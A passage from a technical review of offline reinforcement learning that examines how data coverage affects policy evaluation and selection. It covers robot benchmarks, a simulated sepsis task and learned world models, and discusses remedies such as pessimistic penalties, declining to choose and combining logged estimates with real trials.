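Van der Laan and colleagues then collected new logs for the same four robots by mixing the target policies, as they had for their further Hopper test, so about one episode in 11 came from the policy under evaluation. With 3,200 validation transitions, pairwise validation had an error of 0.091, or 0.088 with importance weights. This is less than a sixth of the error on the D4RL logs.

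Better coverage could have improved both the candidates and the selection, because van der Laan and colleagues also trained new Q-functions on the new logs. On the D4RL logs, all 60 candidates may have been poor, in which case no selector could have given an accurate prediction. They can't all have been equally poor, since selecting by squared TD error gave noticeably worse candidates than the other selectors did. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better candidates and how much from better selection. Comparing each selector's choice with the most accurate of the 60 would separate the two effects.

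If a team's selected Q-functions have a large error, holding back more of the same log for validation is unlikely to fix it. Some data from the candidate policies could improve both training and selection. But as on the Hopper grids, these errors don't show which policy a team would choose.

### Simulated patients with sepsis

The robot benchmarks suggest that coverage matters a great deal, but *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) found a much smaller effect in a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and may have diabetes. At each step, a policy decides whether to give each of three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation), so there are eight possible combinations. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and logged episodes last at most 20 steps.

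Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies by varying network size, learning rate and training length. They scored the policies on 10,000 separate episodes in which treatment was random, and repeated the experiment ten times. The approximate model in the table is a learned simulator.

| Evaluator | Mean rank correlation | Regret of the top-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 | Consistently among the lowest |
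| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 | Consistently among the lowest |
| Approximate model | 0.66 | Higher than FQE's |
| Doubly robust, with FQE | 0.64 | Sometimes above 0.5 |

With any of these evaluators, a shortlist of five nearly always contained a policy close to the best. Squared TD error and the values from the policies' own training did much worse. Their correlations were below 0.3 in absolute value, and even their shortlists had high regret.

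The approximate model, which Tang and Wiens had trained to predict the average change in a patient's condition, scored almost every policy close to zero. In the simulator, a vital sign can be normal or high but nothing in between, so the average of the two describes a patient who can't exist. Such a patient may never clearly recover or die, and since all the reward comes at the end, the predicted return would stay near zero. This plausibly explains the low scores, though Tang and Wiens didn't test it. The small differences between scores still put the policies in a reasonable order.

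To test the effect of coverage, Tang and Wiens replaced the random treatment in the validation data with a near-optimal policy that chose at random only 10% of the time. They kept the number of episodes and the 96 candidates the same. Regret was generally slightly higher, but FQE still selected good policies. A mixture of 5,000 episodes of each kind also worked well, even for importance sampling, which treated the mixture as though it came from a single policy.

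The simulation's design probably made narrow data less harmful than it would be in a hospital. Patients could start in any of 606 non-terminal states, so in 10,000 episodes each starting state came up about 26 times for patients without diabetes and about seven times for those with it, regardless of the policy. Real logs don't guarantee this coverage, because patients rarely arrive at random points in the course of a disease. The near-optimal policy also kept trying every treatment. If its random choices were uniform, each treatment it didn't prefer had a probability of just over 1% at every step.

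The choice of candidates also matters, because a log from a near-optimal policy covers bad policies poorly and FQE could overestimate them. Tang and Wiens limited FQE's training targets to the range from −1 to 1, so a poorly covered policy couldn't be rated above one that saves every patient, and errors couldn't keep growing from round to round. The episodes were also short. The experiment didn't vary these conditions separately, so it doesn't show which of them protected FQE. Tang and Wiens warn that short episodes, complete observations and a small set of actions may limit how far their results apply.

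They also proposed a two-stage procedure that takes less computation than running FQE on every policy. It uses weighted importance sampling to shortlist 24 of the 96 policies, then FQE to pick one. Importance sampling needs only one model of the behaviour policy, however many candidates there are, while FQE needs a new sequence of regressions for each candidate. With 20 rounds per policy, shortlisting cuts the number of FQE regressions from 1,920 to 480.

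With this shortlist, regret was as low as with FQE alone or slightly lower, including on the near-optimal log. Regret was higher when the validation data had only 500 episodes, probably because importance sampling had become too noisy to make a good shortlist. Keeping a quarter of the candidates also allows for a fairly inaccurate ranking. By a formula that Tang and Wiens derive, even a random shortlist of 24 would include at least one of the five best policies 77% of the time. A team with much poorer coverage couldn't rely on importance sampling in the same way, because a good policy that nobody in the log followed might get little weight and be dropped before the FQE step.

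Later work on real patients, such as the Michigan diuretic study, had no simulator in which to check its choices like this.

### Robot policies in learned world models

A learned simulator is often called a world model, especially when it predicts images. A team that has trained one can run any number of policies in it. In a brief review, Ariq and Ahmad describe two robotics studies from 2025, *WorldEval* and *WorldGym*, that ran policies in video-generating models. Both reported that policy rankings in the model partly agreed with rankings on physical robots. Ariq and Ahmad note that neither study tested how selection changes as the number of candidate policies grows.

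A high correlation across a few policies also doesn't show whether the evaluator will correctly score a policy that fails in a new way. Suppose a world model learns only from videos of a robot successfully picking up a cup. If a policy closes the gripper too early and knocks the cup over, the model may still predict a successful grasp, because its training videos show no other outcome, and so give the policy too high a score. The logged videos would not reveal the mistake.

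In their own study, from November 2026, Ariq and Ahmad used two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. They trained policies with three algorithms and three random seeds, and saved five versions from each run, which made 45 policies per robot. Their world model is a set of five neural networks trained on 500,000 transitions to predict the robot's next state. They ran each policy in the model 128 times for 500 steps, and estimated its true return from 50 episodes in the original simulator.

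The model ranked the policies very well. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. Ignoring ties, the model put about 98% and 90% of the 990 pairs in the right order. The table gives the normalized regret of the policies that each method chose.

| Method | Real episodes used to choose | Cheetah | Walker |
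|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0 | 0.189 | 0.131 |
| World model | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.069 |
| World model plus real trials | 16 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| World model plus real trials | 64 | 0.0001 | 0.018 |
| Real trials only | 16 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Real trials only | 64 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Without any real trials, the policies selected with the world model were better than those selected with FQE on both robots. One likely reason is that a single model evaluated all 45 policies, so some of its errors were shared across policies and cancelled in the ranking. FQE trains a separate Q-function for each policy, so its errors are less likely to be shared. A more pessimistic score, which penalized policies when the five networks disagreed, gave similar results to the plain model.

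The paper doesn't establish that the model would work under poor coverage. It describes the 500,000 training transitions only as "pooled", without saying which policies collected them. If they came from the candidates' own training runs, the model was trained on behaviour much like what it had to evaluate. The data would then resemble the logs in which van der Laan and colleagues deliberately included every target policy, and errors there were small. A hospital that wants to evaluate a treatment rule nobody has followed would have very different data.

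Even with a good ranking, choosing from a longer list of candidates increased regret on one robot, the walker. Ariq and Ahmad drew 200 lists each of 8, 16 and 32 policies from the 45. On the walker, the regret of the model's choice rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. A longer list gives the model more chances to overestimate a policy enough to rank it first. Some increase would occur anyway, because the best of 32 policies is usually better than the best of 8. But if returns were evenly spread, the regret of a random pick would grow by only about a fifth, while the model's regret grew by three-quarters. On the cheetah, where the ranking was almost perfect, regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001.

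These figures come from overlapping lists of the same 45 policies, with one world model per robot, so they show that the effect can occur but not how common it is. The walker's model also underestimated the best returns (the highest true return was 171, and the highest prediction was 136.5), which may have made the top policies harder to tell apart.

Ariq and Ahmad's method, RAVEL, is meant to reduce the number of real trials needed to choose a policy by using a world model. It runs two policies from the same starting conditions in both the real environment and the model, then uses the results to correct the model's predicted difference between the policies. A few such trials should be enough if the model makes similar errors for both policies from the same start. In the experiment, the errors for the two policies had an average correlation of only 0.007 on the cheetah and 0.09 on the walker.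 Over 500 steps, the policies soon took the robot into different states, so sharing a starting point did little to make the errors similar.

On the walker, RAVEL beat a method that used only real trials when both had 16 or 32 episodes, but lost when both had 64. By Ariq and Ahmad's measure, it reduced the number of episodes needed by a factor of 1.33 on the walker and not at all on the cheetah, short of their target of a factor of two. On the cheetah, correcting the model with 16 episodes raised the regret from 0.0004 to 0.003, probably because the few trials were noisier than the model's predictions.

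RAVEL can also certify that a policy is the best on the list, but with eight trials per policy it certified only 13.2% of its choices on the cheetah and none on the walker. Its confidence intervals were too wide to settle most choices because they have to hold for every pair of policies and at every stage of testing. With eight policies and a 5% chance of failure, the margin after eight trials is about 1.6 times the largest possible error. The intervals contained the true differences more than 99% of the time.

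The study's final experiment was its closest test of poor coverage. Ariq and Ahmad further trained ten policies for each robot inside the world model without collecting new data, so the policies could move towards states the model had not been trained on. Their real returns fell by an average of 22 points on the cheetah and 29 on the walker, but the model predicted drops of only 5 and 17. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 329 to 150, while its predicted return rose slightly, from 372 to 373. Checking with two or four real trials detected none of these failures on either robot. Eight trials detected two-thirds of them on the cheetah and none on the walker.

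## Remedies: pessimism, declining to choose, and a few real trials

Many of the bad choices on the benchmarks came from greatly overestimating a few poor policies. A team can penalize uncertain estimates, keep its current policy when the evidence is weak, or test some candidates in real trials.

### Why the highest estimate is often wrong

Choosing the highest estimate favours poorly covered policies even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose five candidate policies are each worth 1, and the log covers them so well that their estimates are exact. The log barely covers five others, each worth 0, so their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2.

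Each of the five bad policies has a 31% chance of an estimate above 1. The chance that at least one gets such an estimate is $1 - 0.69^5$, so the highest estimate belongs to a bad policy about 84% of the time, while a random pick is bad only 50% of the time. With ten uncovered policies instead of five, the highest estimate belongs to a bad one 97.5% of the time.

The standard remedy is pessimism. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to choose the policy with the highest value of

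$$\text{estimate} - \alpha \times \text{uncertainty},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, the covered policies keep their scores of 1. With a penalty of one standard deviation, a bad policy needs an estimate above 3 to win, and with two it needs more than 5.

Pessimism leads to worse choices when the uncovered policies are the good ones. The table shows the chance of choosing a policy worth 0, first in the original example and then with the two groups' true values swapped. Since the good policies are worth 1, this chance is also the average regret.

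| Selection rule | Uncovered policies are bad | Uncovered policies are good |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 50% | 50% |
| Highest estimate | 84% | 0.3% |
| Estimate minus one standard deviation | 29% | 16% |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 3% | 71% |

The larger penalty almost eliminates bad choices in the first case but does worse than random choice in the second. The smaller penalty beats random choice in both, which was impossible in the two-environment example because the log contained nothing about the critical state. Here, even the noisy estimates contain some information.

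The best penalty depends on how often uncovered policies are bad. Of the three rules that use the estimates, choosing the highest estimate has the lowest average regret if uncovered policies are bad less than 22% of the time. A penalty of one standard deviation is best between 22% and 68%, and a penalty of two standard deviations is best above 68%. If a near-optimal policy collected the log, most departures from it are probably worse. This fits a result discussed in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), that choosing by a lower bound beats choosing by an upper bound with such logs.

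Pessimism can improve the choice of policy while making the estimates less accurate. In the original example, subtracting one standard deviation raises the mean absolute error for the uncovered policies from 1.6 to 2.3 but cuts bad choices from 84% to 29%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues similarly think that adding pessimism to their selectors is unlikely to make evaluation more accurate but might help a team choose a better policy, though they didn't test this.

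### Error estimates where the log has no data

The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. Suppose the true standard deviation for the uncovered policies is 2, but the evaluator reports 0.5. Subtracting two reported standard deviations then lowers each estimate by only 1, and the team chooses a bad policy 58% of the time, which is again worse than choosing at random.

Evaluators are especially likely to report too little uncertainty where coverage is poor. Resampling the log, for example, can't reveal states that the log lacks. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) cites earlier work by Kostrikov and Nachum, which found that intervals from resampling were overconfident, particularly with small samples and poor coverage. Training several networks and measuring their disagreement has a similar weakness, because networks trained on the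 same records can make the same mistake in an unlogged state.

Importance sampling can give an untested policy a standard error of 0. In the earlier example with 50 records, policy B's estimate and standard error are both 0 whenever the log lacks the rare action. If every reward is negative, policy B then ranks first and gets no penalty.

### A lower bound for imperfect simulators

The pessimistic algorithm with the partial-coverage guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are among the candidate simulators. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. It allows every simulator to be wrong somewhere, as long as each good policy has a simulator that is accurate in the states that policy visits.

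For a simulator $M$ and a policy $\pi$, their lower bound is

$$\mathrm{LB}(M,\pi) = J_M(\pi) - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(e_M(\pi) + V_{\max}\,u_M(\pi)\Big).$$

$J_M(\pi)$ is the return that the simulator predicts, and $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The penalty for poor coverage, $u_M(\pi)$, is the share of simulated time that the policy spends in states and actions whose coverage ratio exceeds a chosen cutoff. The team can calculate this penalty without new data by comparing the simulated runs with an estimate of the logged distribution.

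The term $e_M(\pi)$ measures the simulator's errors on the rest of the log. For a test function $g$, which assigns a value to each state, it is the absolute value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[w(s,a)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s\sim M}[g(\tilde s)] - g(s')\big)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the coverage ratio, set to zero above the cutoff. The bound uses the test function that gives the largest result. Because the formula averages the errors without squaring them, it avoids the double-sampling problem. The bound holds up to three kinds of error: sampling error, errors in the estimated logged distribution, and the failure of the test functions to include the policy's true value function.

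The algorithm scores each policy by its highest lower bound over all the simulators, then picks the policy with the highest score. The score is still pessimistic because, when all the bounds hold, the highest is still a lower bound on the policy's value, and the tightest one. Up to the errors above, the chosen policy does nearly as well as any candidate that the log covers and for which at least one simulator is accurate in the states the candidate visits.

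Dong and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an environment much like a building with several rooms. The first action chooses a room, and the second action that leads to the reward is different in each room. Every simulator must use the same rule for all the rooms, so none can be right about all of them. Fitting one simulator and planning in it does no better than guessing the second action, which loses three-quarters of the best return when there are four rooms. But each policy enters only one room, and at least one simulator is right about that room.

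The penalty can be severe in long problems. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If a policy spends 1% of its simulated time in poorly covered states, the penalty is $100 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 100$, as large as the highest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for the same 1% is only a tenth of the highest possible return.

In a one-dimensional control problem, Dong and colleagues gave the algorithm seven policies and five simulators, each accurate in only part of the state space. The algorithm chose the best policy, while Minimax Model Learning (MML), an earlier method, chose a worse one because it penalized simulators for errors in states that the policy wouldn't visit.

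They also tested selection on D4RL logs of two simulated robots, using five random seeds. Each list had five policies, trained with different learned simulators. The table gives the average true return of the selected policies, with standard deviations in brackets. For MML, it gives the result for whichever of three versions had the best average. MOPO trains one policy on all the simulators together.

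| Log | MOPO | Best MML version | New bound, linear test functions | New bound, quadratic test functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 175 (95) | 379 (466) | 592 (523) | 809 (503) |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 184 (94) | 161 (132) | 261 (158) | 243 (134) |
| Hopper, expert | 80 (63) | 94 (88) | 118 (62) | 121 (73) |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 600 (668) | 3,858 (1,231) | 3,290 (1,753) | 2,484 (1,527) |
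| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | −487 (48) | −77 (253) | 207 (510) | 193 (432) |

The new bound had a higher average than MML on four of the five logs, but with five seeds and large standard deviations, the result on any single log is weak evidence. The table leaves out a random pick and the best policy on each list, so it doesn't show whether any method beat chance or how much regret remained.

### When a lower bound is the wrong criterion

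When a team can test several policies before deploying one, ranking them by a lower bound on their value can exclude the policy most worth testing. Suppose policy A is certain to return 1.0 and B is certain to return 0.9, while C is equally likely to return 0 or 1.6. If the team must deploy one without testing, A has the highest expected return. If it can test two and deploy the better one, testing A and B gives a return of 1.0, while testing A and C gives 1.0 or 1.6, an average of 1.3. A lower bound ranks C last, so the team would test A and B.

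In *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) propose ranking policies by a criterion that suits the ranking's purpose. Their method, BayesDICE, learns a probability distribution over the coverage ratios that convert logged rewards into a policy's value. Drawing many sets of ratios from this distribution gives a range of plausible values for each policy. The method then draws values for all the policies at once, scores every possible ranking by the team's criterion, and keeps the one with the best average score.

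They tested this on a two-armed bandit (a one-step choice between two actions) and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Rankings built for a criterion did best on that criterion. Ranking by the lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the mean or the upper bound. Both tasks are simple, but the results are direct evidence that pessimism can make selection worse.

The distributions also seemed well calibrated. Across 200 random logs for each of four tasks, BayesDICE's intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. They may not do so when the log has gaps, because BayesDICE calculates each value as a weighted average of logged rewards. The reward in an unlogged state can't affect that average, whatever the weights.

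### Declining to choose

Koul and colleagues used logs from four mazes and three walking robots to test whether an evaluator declines to answer when it should. For each question, the evaluator gets two policies with their starting states and predicts which will have the higher return over the next 10 to 50 steps. They removed questions where the returns differed by less than 10, which would have been close to a coin toss. Their default evaluator trains 100 simulators and takes a majority vote. It uses the size of the majority as its confidence and declines to answer when this is below a threshold.

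On HalfCheetah, the majority was wrong on 36% to 39% of the questions, depending on the log. In most tests, the evaluator answered at least half of the questions at every threshold, because so many answers tied for the highest confidence. A team therefore couldn't pick out, say, the most confident tenth.

The relation between errors and the share of questions answered was also similar for logs from expert, mediocre and random policies. Koul and colleagues expected a good measure of confidence to reflect such differences. They suggest that the questions may have been so varied that they were hard with any log, or that the large logs may have produced similar simulators. Agreement among the simulators was a poor guide to which log to trust.

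A more recent method declines patient by patient. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, study a single choice between two treatments:

1. On half of the training data, find the treatment rule with the highest estimated value, along with every rule that is nearly as good.
2. From each of these rules, make a version that declines to choose for patients where it disagrees with the top rule.
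3. On the other half, pick the best of these versions, with a small bonus for declining.
4. Use current practice wherever the chosen rule declines.
5. On separate test data, calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over current practice, and adopt the new rule only if the bound is above zero.

The method tries several sizes of bonus and makes the final test stricter to allow for the extra attempts. In more than 2,000 simulated trials, it kept the rate of false adoptions at or below the intended 5%. With at least 1,000 records, it found improvements more often than the alternatives did, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer records, it worked better to test the rule with the highest estimate, without declining to choose for anyone.

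Deferring to current practice can also improve coverage. In the earlier example of eight straight days of diuretic treatment, the importance weight was about 5,600. If the policy defers to clinicians on all but one of those days, the weight falls to about 2.9.

Sawarni and colleagues' method handles noisy data, not missing data. It assumes that every type of patient has at least a probability $\kappa$ of getting each treatment, and its regret bound grows with $1/\kappa^2$. Lowering $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger, and at zero it gives no guarantee. The method also leaves out decisions that affect later ones, where many coverage problems begin.

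Strict testing, like pessimism, can reject good policies because the data cover them poorly. In the example where the uncovered policies are the good ones, suppose the team's current policy is one of those worth 0. Dividing a 5% test among the five uncovered candidates means subtracting about 2.3 standard deviations from each estimate. The team would then keep its current policy 84% of the time, even though all five candidates are better.

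### What coverage diagnostics miss

A team could also decide in advance to decline if coverage is too poor. The effective sample size is a common diagnostic. For importance weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of records when all the weights are equal, and 1 when one record has all the weight. With weights for individual states and actions, the number of records divided by $n_{\text{eff}}$ estimates the average coverage ratio, $C^\pi$.

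*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests rough thresholds for an estimated coverage ratio. Below 30, it describes the data as reasonable for pessimistic methods. Between 30 and 100, it recommends checking the resulting policy with OPE before deployment. Above 100, or when a few weights are extremely large, it recommends collecting more data or moving the policy closer to the behaviour policy before deploying it.

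These thresholds don't account for the size of the log. With 300 records, a ratio of 30 leaves an effective sample of only 10, while with a million records, a ratio of 100 leaves 10,000. Whether 10,000 is enough depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how close the candidates are.

The diagnostic can also miss the worst gaps. The earlier state that makes up 0.1% of the logged distribution and 20% of the target policy's time has a correct weight of 200. A log of 1,000 independent transitions can easily miss this state. If every other state has the same weight, about 0.8, the effective sample size is then 1,000, the maximum possible. One visit to the rare state would lower it to about 25, so the diagnostic gives a warning only if the log already contains some of the data that the team is worried about missing.

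The average weight is another check. It should be close to 1, but it is 0.8 in the log without the rare state, which suggests that a fifth of the policy's time is missing from the log. Weighted importance sampling rescales the weights, which hides the shortfall. The check also requires accurate weights, which hospitals have to estimate, as does anyone using the importance-weighted validation of van der Laan and colleagues.

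A good score on either check doesn't show that a particular evaluator is accurate. FQE and simulators can generalize beyond the logged states, and importance weights don't measure whether they do so correctly.

### Combining the log with real trials

If a team can try some policies, it can use the logged estimates to decide which to try first. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, treat both the logged estimate and the return from each real episode as noisy measurements of a policy's true value. Apart from what similar policies reveal, the two combine into a weighted average,

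$$\frac{\hat J/\sigma_{\text{log}}^2 + N\bar r/\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{log}}^2 + N/\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2},$$

where $\hat J$ is the logged estimate, $\bar r$ is the average return from $N$ trials, and the two $\sigma$ terms are the standard deviations of the errors. If the logged estimate is typically off by 10 and single episodes vary by 40, the logged estimate counts as much as 16 trials.

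The method also compares the actions that two policies would take in a sample of logged states, and assumes that policies with similar actions have similar values. A trial of one policy therefore changes the estimates for similar policies. The team next tries the policy with the highest upper bound, because overestimating a policy at this stage wastes only one trial. When the trials run out, the team deploys the policy with the highest estimated value.

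Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine control tasks with 50 candidate policies each, and on four simulated manipulation tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. On the manipulation tasks, its regret fell to less than half that of selection by FQE in under 100 trials. Without the logged estimates, it had a higher regret after 100 trials than FQE had without any trials. Spreading trials evenly over the policies, with no logged estimates, did worse than FQE at every number of trials tested.

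So on those tasks the logged estimates were worth more than 100 trials, though the study gives no single figure for the trials saved. The November 2026 world-model study found a smaller benefit, a reduction in real episodes by a factor of 1.33 at best.

Konyushkova and colleagues also used a real robot arm that stacks objects, choosing among 20 policies at a time. FQE already ranked these well. The combined method achieved lower regret after fewer than 200 evaluations, but each evaluation took five stacking attempts, so the total could be nearly 1,000. The results also varied a lot between repetitions.

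Poor estimates from logged data can make the trials less useful. With 50 trials on the control tasks, the method always improved on its initial estimates. But when those estimates came from a weaker evaluator, such as importance sampling, ignoring them could work better.

Poor coverage is likely to cause this problem because the model assumes that the logged estimates for all policies have errors of the same typical size, centred on zero. Suppose the estimate for one uncovered policy is 60 too high, but the model's typical error is still set at about 10. With the same trial noise as before, and ignoring similar policies, the combined estimate is still 30 too high after 16 trials of that policy. It takes 80 trials to reduce the error to 10. The method re-estimates the typical error as results come in, which should help, but a single size can't fit both well-covered and poorly covered policies.

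The similarity measure has a related weakness. It scores two policies as identical if they act alike in every logged state, even if they behave very differently in states that the log lacks. A good result for one then raises the estimate for the other.

Trials are also far more informative for some problems than for others. In the Michigan data, about 6.2% of patients died. A trial would need about 4,300 patients for each rule to detect a drop in mortality of one percentage point at two standard errors. A hospital can't run trials that large for a long list of candidates, and some may be too dangerous to try. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that the robot's hardware stops unsafe behaviour.

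Konyushkova and colleagues' method uses only the return from each trial, but the trial also records states that the log may have lacked. In the Hopper experiment, most selectors became more accurate as the share of data from the target policy rose. Adding the trial records to the data used for FQE or a simulator could therefore improve the estimates as well as test them. Konyushkova and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out because it would make the method more complex and require more computation.
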